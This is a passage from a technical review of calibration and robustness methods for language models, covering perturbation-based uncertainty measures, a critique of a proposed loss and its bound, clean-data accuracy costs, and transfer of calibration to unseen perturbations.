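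$$U_{\text{total}}=U_{\text{within}}+U_{\text{between}}.$$

The first part is the average spread among answers to the same wording, and the second is the spread between the average answers to different wordings.

When GPT-3.5 answered each question six times, using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC from 0.790 to 0.849 on TriviaQA and from 0.668 to 0.696 on Natural Questions, without reducing accuracy. The number of answers was the same, so the improvement came from varying the wording. A developer who would otherwise ask only once must generate the paraphrases and five more answers.

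Cox and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but they measured only AUROC. A spread isn't a probability, so a developer would have to convert it into one before measuring its calibration.

A comparison of two Llama 2 models suggests that the extra training a chat model receives after learning to predict text may make its answers depend more on wording. With 12 answers per question on TriviaQA, using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat model but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model, which had no such extra training.

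Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question alone and put a neutral sentence in front of it. One of their arithmetic problems about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, begins with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They collect 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with different opening sentences, then calculate what they call cross-contextual consistency (C3):

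$$\text{C3}=1-\tilde{D}\bigl(P,\,P^{\text{alt}}\bigr).$$

$P$ is the distribution of answers to the original question, $P^{\text{alt}}$ is the average distribution for the altered versions, and $\tilde{D}$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The table gives averages over 16 models for four of the six benchmarks. "Repeats" means agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, and "paraphrases" means agreement across rewordings.

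| Benchmark | ECE, repeats | ECE, paraphrases | ECE, C3 | AUROC, repeats | AUROC, paraphrases | AUROC, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 0.393 | 0.411 | 0.166 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.072 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.224 | 0.271 | 0.189 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.382 | 0.406 | 0.338 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

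C3 had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC on all six benchmarks. Paraphrasing did worse than simple repetition on both measures on every benchmark, which contradicts Cox and colleagues. Wu and colleagues suspect that the paraphrasing program sometimes changed the meaning of the question. The two studies also used different models and measures of agreement, so the reason for the contradiction is unclear.

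Another weakness in C3's definition is that a model can score 1 when at most half its answers are right. This happens if it splits its answers evenly between two options both with and without the added sentence, because the two distributions are then identical. With only 30 answers sampled for each version of the question, the measured distributions will seldom match exactly, which may hide the problem in practice. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 60 answers per question and a second model to judge which answers are equivalent.

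### Errors that never change

Stability tests can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent only if the model's standard answer and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found a large group of stable wrong answers in the MMLU statistics questions, where C3's AUROC was only 0.597. In the invented example, 12 of the 80 unchanged answers are also wrong.

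A changing answer is therefore stronger evidence that a model doesn't know than a stable answer is that it does. The two approaches conflict because training for consistent answers removes flips, including those that would have revealed a guess. If a model answers "Seine" under three wordings of a question and "Loire" under two, a developer can see that it is unsure. If training makes it answer "Loire" every time, it is still wrong, and the developer no longer has that warning.

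### Penalizing sensitivity that exceeds doubt

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes a loss that accepts either stability or doubt. Let $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ be the model's output, $x'$ a randomly perturbed version of $x$, $D$ a divergence and $H(x)$ the entropy of the output on the unperturbed input. The model's sensitivity is the average change in its output:

$$S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[D\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

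The full loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}D\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\text{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')]\bigr)+\beta\max\bigl(0,\,S(x)-\lambda H(x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term rewards correct answers, the second is a consistency loss, and the third penalizes sensitivity above $\lambda$ times the entropy. With $\lambda=1$, a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02 give a penalty of 0.32, while a sensitivity of 0.11 and an entropy of 0.14 give no penalty. The model can reduce the penalty by becoming more stable or less confident.

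The "sg" in the loss stops the gradient on the perturbed side, so the consistency term moves the clean output towards the perturbed one. Most methods do the opposite, because the clean output is more likely to be right. The third term can also lower confidence on a clean question because a misspelt copy confuses the model, even if the model nearly always gets the clean version right. If an edit changes the meaning but the model gives the same confident output, the last two terms are zero.

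The paper's main theoretical claim is that a low score $S(x)-\lambda H(x)$ limits the worst-case risk:

$$R^{\text{rob}}(x)\le R(x)+L_D\bigl(S(x)-\lambda H(x)\bigr)+\kappa(x).$$

$R(x)$ is the risk on the original input, and $R^{\text{rob}}(x)$ is the highest risk under any permitted perturbation. $L_D$ is a constant that links changes in output to changes in risk, and $\kappa(x)$ is a correction that is zero when the model's probabilities are right.

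The proof doesn't establish the claimed limit. It starts with the supremum, the largest change in output under any permitted perturbation, and replaces it with the average change $S(x)$. The average can be smaller, so this step can make the limit too low. The proof also assumes that $\lambda H$ is at least as large as $\psi(H)$ and subtracts $\lambda H$ in its place, which lowers the limit again. Even subtracting $\psi(H)$ is unsupported, because the proof adds and subtracts the same quantity and later drops the part it added.

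A small example shows that the bound is false. Suppose a model chooses between two options with a correct probability of 90%, so its risk is 0.10 and its entropy is 0.325. Nine of ten equally likely perturbations leave its output unchanged, and the tenth lowers its confidence to 60%, where the risk is 0.40. If $D$ is the difference in probability, the largest change is 0.30 and the average is 0.03. With $L_D$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, the bound gives 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.325 = −0.195, but the worst-case risk is 0.40, and risk cannot be negative. The third term of the loss is also zero here, so it does not train the model to handle the bad perturbation.

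A more basic problem is that the paper calculates risk from the model's own probabilities. If risk means the chance of error, it is one minus the model's confidence, so a model with 99% confidence in a wrong answer has a risk of 1%. Even a valid bound on this quantity would not limit how often the model is wrong.

The experiments can't make up for the faulty proof, because the paper names neither the models nor the datasets, so nobody can repeat the tests. It reports that ECE on question answering fell from 0.142 to 0.058, compared with 0.071 for temperature scaling. The idea could still work, but training on perturbed inputs with correct labels already penalizes confident mistakes on them, and it doesn't need a rule for matching entropy to sensitivity.

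### Whether the information survives

Accuracy can fall on a perturbed input either because the edit destroyed information that the answer depends on or because the model failed to use information that is still there. Training can fix only the second problem.

If several original inputs $x$ could have produced the perturbed input $x'$, the best possible probability for an answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x')=\sum_x P(x\mid x')\,P(y\mid x).$$

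When all the possible originals of a perturbed input support the same answer equally strongly, the probability of that answer doesn't change. "Whihc river flows throuhg the centre of Paris?" still has one obvious reading, so training should restore the model's accuracy and keep its confidence steady. Until accuracy recovers, confidence should be lower. When the possible originals have different answers, as with "The shop is noe open", where "noe" could be "now" or "not", even a perfect reader should be less sure.

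Current models don't reliably distinguish input changes that should lower their confidence from those that shouldn't. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a model that chooses among listed answers on documents with all the relevant evidence removed. Its average confidence was 57%, and two fine-tuned versions averaged 67% and 83%, close to their confidence when the evidence was present. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered a model's confidence by about 4.8 points, while conflicting information had no detectable effect. Whether 4.8 points is enough depends on how much accuracy fell.

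Confidence can also change when no information is lost. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that adding irrelevant evidence lowered confidence by most measures, but irrelevant passages raised it in the NOVA experiments.

A direct test would be to train the same model in three ways on the same perturbed data: with a consistency loss, with correct labels, and with both. Before training, researchers would have people try to answer the perturbed questions, to separate edits that leave the answer recoverable from edits that don't. They would then report accuracy, ECE and AUROC for each group of edits.

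If invariance is right for recoverable questions, consistency training should restore accuracy on them to its level on clean inputs. If confidence held steady but accuracy stayed low, that would be evidence against invariance. On unrecoverable questions, accuracy can't return to its clean level, so a model that keeps its clean confidence will be overconfident.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) offers a design for part of this test. It replaces the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and records the model's stated and token-probability confidence. High confidence in the new option would be justified, so the important figure is the model's confidence when it picks one of the other options.

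Researchers could test whether instability should count as doubt by perturbing each question again after training and checking whether changed answers still predict errors better than the model's confidence alone. If they do, the extra model calls are worth considering. If they don't, the researchers would still need to check whether the model had learned the right answers or had only become consistent in its wrong ones.

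## What robust calibration training costs on clean data

When most inputs are clean, a small loss on clean data can outweigh a large gain on misspelt text. Suppose 5% of the questions a system receives contain typos, and a training method helps the model answer ten more of every 100 misspelt questions correctly but makes it answer one fewer of every 100 clean ones correctly. The gain adds 0.5 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracts 0.95, so overall accuracy falls by 0.45 points.

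Robust calibration training can have four drawbacks on clean data. The model may answer fewer questions correctly. Its confidence may stop matching its accuracy, usually because it has become underconfident. Its confidence may also separate right answers from wrong ones less well, and training may take more compute. Underconfidence is often the easiest of these to fix, because a developer can raise confidence by lowering the softmax temperature. Changing the temperature can't restore lost accuracy. With two classes, it also can't change the order of the confidences, so it can't help them separate right answers from wrong ones.

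### Accuracy and calibration by method

The table collects clean-data results for the methods described so far. The mixup figures come from *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2023) and are averages over three text datasets. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, ECE is a percentage, and dashes mark figures that are missing or not comparable.

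| Training | Data and year | Source and test | Accuracy, change | ECE, ordinary | ECE, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Image, 2024 | Emde and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | – | 3.1 | 20.7 |
| Adversarial | Image, 2024 | Emde and colleagues, ImageNet | – | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial | Image, 2024 | Obadinma and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | −9.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, targeting confidence (CAAT) | Image, 2024 | Obadinma and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | −3.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
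| Adversarial, on embeddings (PGD) | Text, 2024 | Raina and colleagues, film reviews | −0.7 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | Text, 2020 | Desai and Durrett, BERT on SNLI | – | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Label smoothing | Text, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, Mistral-7B on MMLU | +0.3 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| Mixup | Text, 2023 | Kim and colleagues, three datasets | +0.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Typos in training | Text, 2026 | Brom, voice commands | +0.3 | – | – |
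| NOVA | Text, 2026 | Liu and colleagues | – | – | – |

The only large accuracy losses in the table come from adversarial training on images, and they depend on how much protection the developer wants. Emde and colleagues compared smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 0.05, where the images are almost clean. The most lightly smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 84.0%, while a model with about eight times as much noise, trained against larger perturbations, had 46.4%. But the second model still had a certified accuracy of 31% at a radius of 1.0, where the first provided no guarantee.

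NOVA's row is empty because its accuracy and ECE were measured on questions with noisy passages. A clean test would give the trained model only the passage that supports the correct answer. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B had an average ECE of 9.3% in that setting, which leaves much less room for improvement than the noisy setting does.

### Label smoothing against a temperature

Label smoothing made calibration much worse in one row of the table and much better in another. The main reason is probably that the ordinary models were not equally well calibrated. Desai and Durrett started with models that were already close to calibrated on data like their training data, and the table gives their ECE (%) on that data. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

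| Model and test | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 8.37 |
| BERT, QQP | 2.71 | 0.97 | 6.33 | 8.16 |
| BERT, SWAG | 2.49 | 0.85 | 10.01 | 10.89 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 8.69 |
| RoBERTa, SWAG | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 11.40 |

Smoothing left six to twelve times as much calibration error as ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. The smoothed models were almost certainly underconfident, since smoothing lowers confidence and the ordinary models' confidence already nearly matched their accuracy.

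Temperature scaling made every smoothed model worse, which is odd. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so searching for the lowest ECE on similar held-out data should seldom do much harm. One possible explanation is that Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature to smoothed targets instead of the true labels, which would have kept the models underconfident.

### Ten ways to train a text classifier

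Kim and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on clean text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, on newsgroup posts on 20 topics, and on TREC questions, which fall into six types. They used either all the training data or a tenth of it, and averaged the results over five runs.

They altered the training text in several ways. Synonym replacement swaps some words for synonyms. Easy data augmentation (EDA) also deletes, reorders and inserts words, and a simpler variant only inserts punctuation marks. They compared these methods with softer losses, including the Brier score, and with an ensemble. The table gives percentages averaged over the three datasets.

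| Training | Accuracy, all data | ECE, all data | Accuracy, 10% of data | ECE, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 5.4 | 87.3 | 7.6 |
| Synonym replacement | 92.4 | 5.0 | 87.1 | 7.0 |
| Inserted punctuation | 92.5 | 5.3 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| EDA | 92.4 | 4.5 | 87.0 | 6.1 |
| Mixup | 92.7 | 4.6 | 87.5 | 6.6 |
| Label smoothing | 92.5 | 5.2 | 87.1 | 6.9 |
| Entropy penalty | 92.5 | 5.3 | 87.2 | 7.3 |
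| Brier loss and entropy penalty | 92.7 | 3.8 | 86.8 | 4.9 |
| Ensemble | 92.9 | 4.4 | 88.2 | 5.1 |
| Brier loss, entropy penalty, mixup and ensemble | 93.1 | 2.7 | 88.3 | 2.5 |

Altering the text lowered average accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and EDA clearly improved calibration more than inserting punctuation did. But the accuracy differences are too small to interpret without confidence intervals, which Kim and colleagues don't give. With all the training data, EDA lowered accuracy on TREC by 0.24 points, or about one of the 500 test questions.

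Kim and colleagues conclude that losses which penalize confidence improve calibration but lower accuracy. The evidence for this is stronger when training data are scarce: in that setting, the Brier loss with an entropy penalty lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. With all the training data, it lowered accuracy on two datasets and raised it on the third.

The costs might also have been higher with stronger settings. Kim and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy, and they reduced the weight of the entropy penalty to 0.001 because 0.1 made the classifiers less accurate. At 0.001, adding the penalty to the usual loss hardly changed ECE either.

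They suggest that EDA and mixup work better because their more varied examples bring the training data closer to unseen text. To test this, they measured distances between the model's internal representations of the altered training texts and the test texts. The newsgroup results don't fit this explanation well. With a tenth of the data, synonym replacement produced the examples farthest from the test texts but almost the lowest ECE of the four text methods, while mixup produced the closest examples but had a higher ECE than synonym replacement.

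The combination in the last row had the highest average accuracy and the lowest ECE at both data sizes, so better calibration need not reduce accuracy if the developer has enough compute for an ensemble. But the comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which might have achieved much of the improvement with less compute. Kim and colleagues also didn't test any of the classifiers on perturbed text.

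### A constrained adapter

Another way to limit overconfidence is to restrict how much fine-tuning can change the model. A LoRA adapter leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha AB.$$

*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) used matrices of 768 by 8 and 8 by 768, so the adapter has about 12,000 numbers, compared with about 590,000 in $W$. A second network, the hyper-network, generated $A$ and $B$ for all the layers of RoBERTa. In a more constrained version, $A$ kept its random starting values and the hyper-network generated only $B$, so fine-tuning could change each weight matrix only along eight random directions.

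The experiments used two hyper-network designs, a small transformer and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP). The table gives averages over three runs. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Adapter | CoLA score | CoLA ECE (%) | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SST-2 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 63.9 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 4.6 |
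| Transformer, $A$ generated | 64.4 | 11.9 | 94.8 | 4.0 |
| Transformer, $A$ fixed | 60.7 | 10.0 | 94.6 | 2.8 |
| MLP, $A$ generated | 63.5 | 11.6 | 94.8 | 3.7 |
| MLP, $A$ fixed | 48.3 | 13.0 | 92.9 | 4.7 |

Fixing $A$ improved the transformer's calibration but lowered its task scores, slightly on SST-2 and more on CoLA. Trojan and Gebala suggest that the constraint stops the model from becoming overconfident. The MLP results count against this as a general explanation, because the same constraint worsened both the MLP's calibration and its task scores.

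The improvement on SST-2 may come mostly from lower confidence. Ordinary LoRA was right on 95.0% of sentences with an ECE of 4.6%, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 99.6%. The same calculation gives about 97.4% for the transformer version with $A$ fixed. Temperature scaling could have lowered confidence by that much without changing any answers, but Trojan and Gebala didn't include it in the comparison.

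Longer training also made calibration worse in every version, even when task scores were still rising. A developer might therefore get a similar tradeoff without a hyper-network by stopping training early. But better calibration doesn't always lower accuracy. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, replacing full fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA lowered ECE from 7.2% to 3.6% and raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.1%.

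### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

There is much less evidence on whether robust training makes confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues found that, on clean images, adversarially trained image models separated right predictions from wrong ones about as well as ordinary models did. NOVA raised AUROC, but with noisy passages. Most of the other studies measured only accuracy and ECE on clean data.

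This is a serious omission, because software that acts on a threshold depends more on the ranking than on calibration. Brom points out that a rule which sets its threshold by counting right and wrong answers uses only the order of the confidences. With a promise of 99% accuracy, the fine-tuned Laya decided 883 of every 1,000 commands after temperature scaling and 882 without it. An underconfident model would therefore cost such a system almost nothing, provided the developer set the threshold using that model's own confidences. A model that ranked its answers less well would send more commands to a person. (With more than two options, a temperature can reorder some answers. For another version of Laya, scaling raised the number of decisions from 180 to 277.)

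A developer can check whether robust training hurts performance on clean data by fitting a separate temperature to the ordinary and robust models, then comparing their Brier scores on that data. Temperature scaling removes much of the difference in calibration, so most of the remaining difference in scores should come from accuracy and from how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

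### Computing time

Most methods that only change the labels or the text add almost no training time. When Kim and colleagues added the Brier loss, the entropy penalty and mixup to one kind of ensemble on TREC, training time rose from 840.7 to 841.9 seconds. A standard ensemble of two models roughly doubled the time for both training and answering.

Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training because each step of the search for an adversarial perturbation requires a forward and backward pass. With ten search steps per update, training takes about eleven times as long as usual. Targeting calibration instead of the ordinary loss adds only about 3%. Emde and colleagues used 350 GPU hours to fine-tune their models and 3,200 for the smoothing needed to certify them. Adding a consistency loss to SetFit more than tripled its training time without improving its results.

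Generating the training data takes more compute than any other part of NOVA. If the average length of 370 tokens applies to all 96,000 responses, Liu and colleagues generated about 35 million tokens with each model. The trained model also writes an assessment of the passages before every answer, so it continues to need extra compute after training.

### What "no cost" means

Papers often claim that a method has no cost because accuracy hardly changed, but a small test can miss a real loss. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is about

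$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 points either way. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of that size, the margin is 2.6 points. Testing both models on the same questions helps, because only questions that exactly one of them gets right provide evidence of a difference. If there are 40 such questions in 1,000, the margin is about 1.2 points.

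Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally accurate. In a non-inferiority test, researchers first choose the largest loss of accuracy they would accept, then claim that a method is no worse only if the whole 95% interval for the difference excludes losses that large or larger.

Brom applied this test to training with typos, allowing a loss of 2 points. Accuracy on clean commands rose by 0.3 points in both languages, with intervals from −0.1 to 0.8 in Portuguese and from −0.2 to 0.8 in English, so the method passed easily. A loss of more than a quarter of a point is unlikely, but the method hasn't been shown to improve clean accuracy, since both intervals include zero.

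The 2-point margin is generous. Brom chose it because a test of 2,000 items can't reliably detect much smaller differences, not because a 2-point loss is harmless, and advises a smaller margin where mistakes are more serious. The Portuguese model was right on about 96.4% of clean commands, so losing 2 points would increase its errors by more than half and put it below the 95% accuracy that Brom's thresholds are meant to guarantee. The intervals are narrow enough to pass a half-point margin too, so the result doesn't depend on using the larger one. But the result covers only accuracy, and the model's calibration or ranking on clean data could still have changed.

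The claim that NOVA improves calibration "without sacrificing task accuracy" is much weaker. The margin of error on a single model's average accuracy could exceed 2 points, so the gains of 1.2 to 1.7 points for three models may be noise, while the loss of about 5 points for Llama-3.1-8B is probably real. Liu and colleagues compared NOVA with a plain prompt, so some of the loss could come from the rules in NOVA's prompt rather than the training.

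### Temperature scaling after robust training

If robust training only makes a model underconfident, a temperature below 1 should restore its calibration on clean data. The guard models that Pinneri and Louizos trained on paraphrases give mixed support for this. Training left both Granite Guardian models underconfident on replies in their original wording, and temperature scaling then brought only the larger model's ECE below what it was before this training. Wang and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, image models trained with mixup usually had slightly more calibration error than models trained the ordinary way.

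The same temperature also raises confidence on perturbed inputs, where the model may not have been underconfident. Suppose a robust model with two options is right on 85% of clean questions at 75% confidence, and on 70% of misspelt ones at 68% confidence. A temperature of 0.63 raises its clean confidence to 85%, which matches its accuracy, but raises its confidence on misspelt questions to 77%. On those questions, the model goes from 2 points underconfident to 7 points overconfident.

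Scaling can also help on both clean and perturbed inputs if the model is underconfident on both. Emde and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet model was probably underconfident on clean images, and the most damaging attack lowered its confidence further. Lowering the temperature would counteract that attack but make attacks that raise confidence in wrong answers more harmful. Researchers would have to search for new attacks after scaling, since Raina and colleagues showed that changing the temperature can alter which attacks succeed.

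If 5% of questions in the example above are misspelt, scaling still reduces the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.6 points to about 0.3. Nearly all of that improvement is on clean questions, however, so an ECE calculated over all the questions could hide the larger error on the misspelt ones.

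## Does the protection carry over to unseen perturbations?

A developer can train a model on typos, paraphrases and misleading passages, but users will also make changes that nobody planned for. The training is much less useful if it only helps with the kinds of perturbation in the training data. Few of the experiments described so far can show whether it helps with new kinds, because many tested the same kinds of noise used in training, and others trained on clean text and never perturbed the test questions.

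### Levels of novelty

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions with keyboard typos in 10% of the words and on questions with one irrelevant sentence added. The test questions could differ from the training data in three ways.

| What is new | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| The amount of noise | Keyboard typos in 20% of the words, or three irrelevant sentences |
| The combination | Typos and an irrelevant sentence in the same question |
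| The family | A paraphrase, or a passage that supports a wrong answer |

A model may do well on the first two tests because it recognizes noise from training. A new family of perturbations better tests whether it has learned anything more general about when its answers are reliable.

The boundary between families of perturbations isn't always clear. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested four language models on nine perturbations at several noise levels, which made 32 conditions. They counted swapped letters and neighbouring-key errors as separate perturbations, but a model trained on one has probably learned much about the other. A stricter test would hold out all five perturbations that change characters and train only on the four that change words.

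"Unseen" also has a limited meaning for language models. A developer can leave a family of perturbations, such as typos or paraphrases, out of the calibration training, but the pretraining text already contains many examples of both.

### Holding out a family

In a fair test, researchers train on some families of perturbations, hold out another, and report the calibration error on each family separately. With typos, paraphrases and distractors, for example, they would train three models, each without a different family, and test every model on all three families. They would also have to choose settings such as the learning rate without looking at results on the held-out family.

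The error on the held-out family means little without two comparisons. One is the error of an ordinary model, because a family may do little harm in the first place. The other is the error of a model trained on that family, which shows how much improvement was possible. Let $E_0$ be the ordinary model's ECE on the family, $E_{\text{seen}}$ the ECE of a model trained on it, and $E_{\text{held}}$ the ECE of a model trained only on the others. The share of the benefit that carries over is

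$$\frac{E_0-E_{\text{held}}}{E_0-E_{\text{seen}}}.$$

If $E_0$ is 20 points, $E_{\text{seen}}$ is 6 and $E_{\text{held}}$ is 13, the share is 7/14, or half. The share is unreliable when its denominator is small, so the three errors should appear beside it.

Results from Yadav and colleagues show why the ordinary model matters. When noise affected 30% of the text, the confidence of two standard language models fell along with their accuracy, although nobody had trained them for this. The confidence of two diffusion language models stayed at 93% or higher while their accuracy collapsed. If a calibration method had produced the first result, its developers might have taken it for successful transfer. (A fall in confidence doesn't have to be the right size. One of the standard models, LLaMA-3-8B, was already 29 points overconfident on clean trivia questions.)

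### Errors that cancel in a pooled score

Researchers sometimes calculate a single ECE over clean and perturbed questions together, which can hide miscalibration on both. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence, and is right on 900 of 1,000 clean questions and 700 of 1,000 perturbed ones. It is right on 1,600 of 2,000 overall, or 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero. But the model is 10 points underconfident on the clean questions and 10 points overconfident on the perturbed ones.

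The pooled ECE also depends on the mix of questions. If all the questions came from a source with noisy text, the model's ECE would rise from zero to 10 points without any change in its behaviour.

Worst-family error avoids this by reporting the largest error in any one family:

$$E_{\text{worst}}=\max_{g}\;\text{ECE}_g,$$

where $g$ runs over the families tested. In the example, it is 10 points.

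However, a maximum over small samples is too high on average, because it tends to select a family whose measured error was inflated by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 80% confidence, and researchers test it on five families with 150 separate questions each. The true error is zero in every family, but the measured error will average about 2.6 points in a typical family and 5.1 points in the worst. With 1,500 questions per family, the worst will average about 1.6 points. Testing more families increases this inflation, so worst-family errors from studies with different numbers of families aren't directly comparable.

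Researchers can remove this selection effect by using half the questions to find the worst perturbation family and the other half to measure its calibration error. The ECE estimate would still be slightly too high in small samples, as it is for any single family.

### Five passages, and a real search engine

For language models, the best evidence on smaller changes comes from NOVA, which trains models to judge retrieved passages before they state their confidence. Liu and colleagues trained with three passages per question and then tested with five. In a separate test, they replaced the passages written by Gemini with Wikipedia passages retrieved by Contriever, a program that searches by meaning. The table gives ECE, averaged over Natural Questions and Bamboogle for the first test and over all four datasets for the second.

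| Model | Five passages: plain prompt | Prompt with rules | NOVA | Contriever: plain prompt | Prompt with rules | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.292 | 0.215 | 0.196 | 0.472 | 0.318 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.157 | 0.517 | 0.336 | 0.306 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.265 | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.286 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.328 | 0.260 | 0.231 | 0.548 | 0.531 | 0.415 |

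NOVA had the lowest ECE of the three for every model in both tests. Liu and colleagues describe the improvements over the plain prompt as 8% and 39%, but the 8% is in percentage points and the 39% is relative to the starting error. In percentage points, the improvements averaged 8 and 19.

As before, the effect of training is the difference between the rules and NOVA columns. It averaged 3 points with five passages and 6 points with three passages on the same two datasets, so about half of the benefit carried over. The benefit shrank partly because there was less error to remove. Even under the plain prompt, all four models were better calibrated with five passages than with three, so the extra passages didn't make the task harder. Training removed 18% of the error that remained with the rules when there were three passages, and 14% when there were five.

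With Contriever, training had a larger effect than in the original tests, averaging 10 points compared with 5. This is encouraging because developers would use real search results. But the plain prompt's error was also larger with Contriever for every model, and almost anything that lowers confidence will help a model that is overconfident and often wrong. AUROC can indicate whether the training did more than that. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.655 with the rules alone to 0.812 with NOVA, so the model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it was 0.685 with NOVA and 0.684 with the plain prompt, so the improvement in ECE may have come mostly from lower confidence overall.

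Neither test holds out a family of perturbations, because the training data already included all four types of passage and the tests changed only their number or source. Liu and colleagues say that real retrieval errors may not fit these categories, and that medical and legal searches remain untested. They could hold out a family using their existing data by removing every counterfactual passage from training and testing on questions that include one. They would also have to delete the rule about contradictory passages from the prompt, since it describes the held-out family to the model.

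### New combinations of familiar edits

There is less evidence on new combinations of perturbations, and the clearest result concerns detection rather than calibration. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, to flag malicious prompts. Training on random mixes of one to four small typing changes raised its detection rate on a fixed bundle of up to five changes from 85.4% to 93.8%, still below the 97.5% on clean text. This is a modest kind of transfer, because the training edits were nearly the same as those in the test.

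### Low confidence beyond the training attack

The boldest claim about unseen perturbations comes from work on image classifiers. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue that ordinary adversarial training transfers poorly because it trains a model to be confident in the correct class everywhere within the permitted perturbation, but doesn't specify how the model should behave just beyond that limit. Low confidence can sensibly extend to larger perturbations because it suits almost any strange image, whereas high confidence in one class becomes wrong once the image has changed enough to belong to another.

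They therefore train the model to become less confident as the perturbation $\delta$ grows. With $K$ classes, $y$ the usual target and $\epsilon$ the size limit, the new target is

$$\tilde{y}=\lambda(\delta)\,y+\bigl(1-\lambda(\delta)\bigr)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Bigl(1-\min\bigl(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}.$$

The exponent $\rho$ controls how quickly the target confidence falls as the perturbation grows. With ten classes and $\rho = 10$, the correct class has a target of 100% on the clean image, about 41% when the perturbation reaches a tenth of the limit, and just over 10% when it reaches half. At the limit, all ten classes have a target of 10%.

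The adversary also differs from the usual one in that it looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. A wrong answer at low confidence does little harm, because the finished classifier rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the model classifies correctly. Half of each training batch is clean images, which trains the model to stay confident on them.

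During training, the attacks are limited only in how much they can change each pixel value. Stutz and colleagues tested larger changes to pixel values and attacks with other limits, such as the number of pixels changed or the total change over the image. They also tested altered borders, noise and blur. For each type of limit, they ran seven attacks designed to raise confidence in wrong answers, and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. They report that their method was more robust to these unseen perturbations than ordinary adversarial training, and more accurate on clean images.

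Training on larger perturbations would leave fewer attacks unseen, but it can also force the classifier to make errors. Stutz and colleagues show this with an example that has only two possible inputs, 0 and $\epsilon$, which belong to different classes. A classifier can label both correctly when they are unperturbed. But an adversary with a limit of $\epsilon$ can turn each input into the other, so ordinary adversarial training requires opposite answers for the same input. If 30% of the examples are at 0, the best error rate this training can achieve is 30%. Their method avoids the conflict because its target at distance $\epsilon$ assigns equal probability to both classes.

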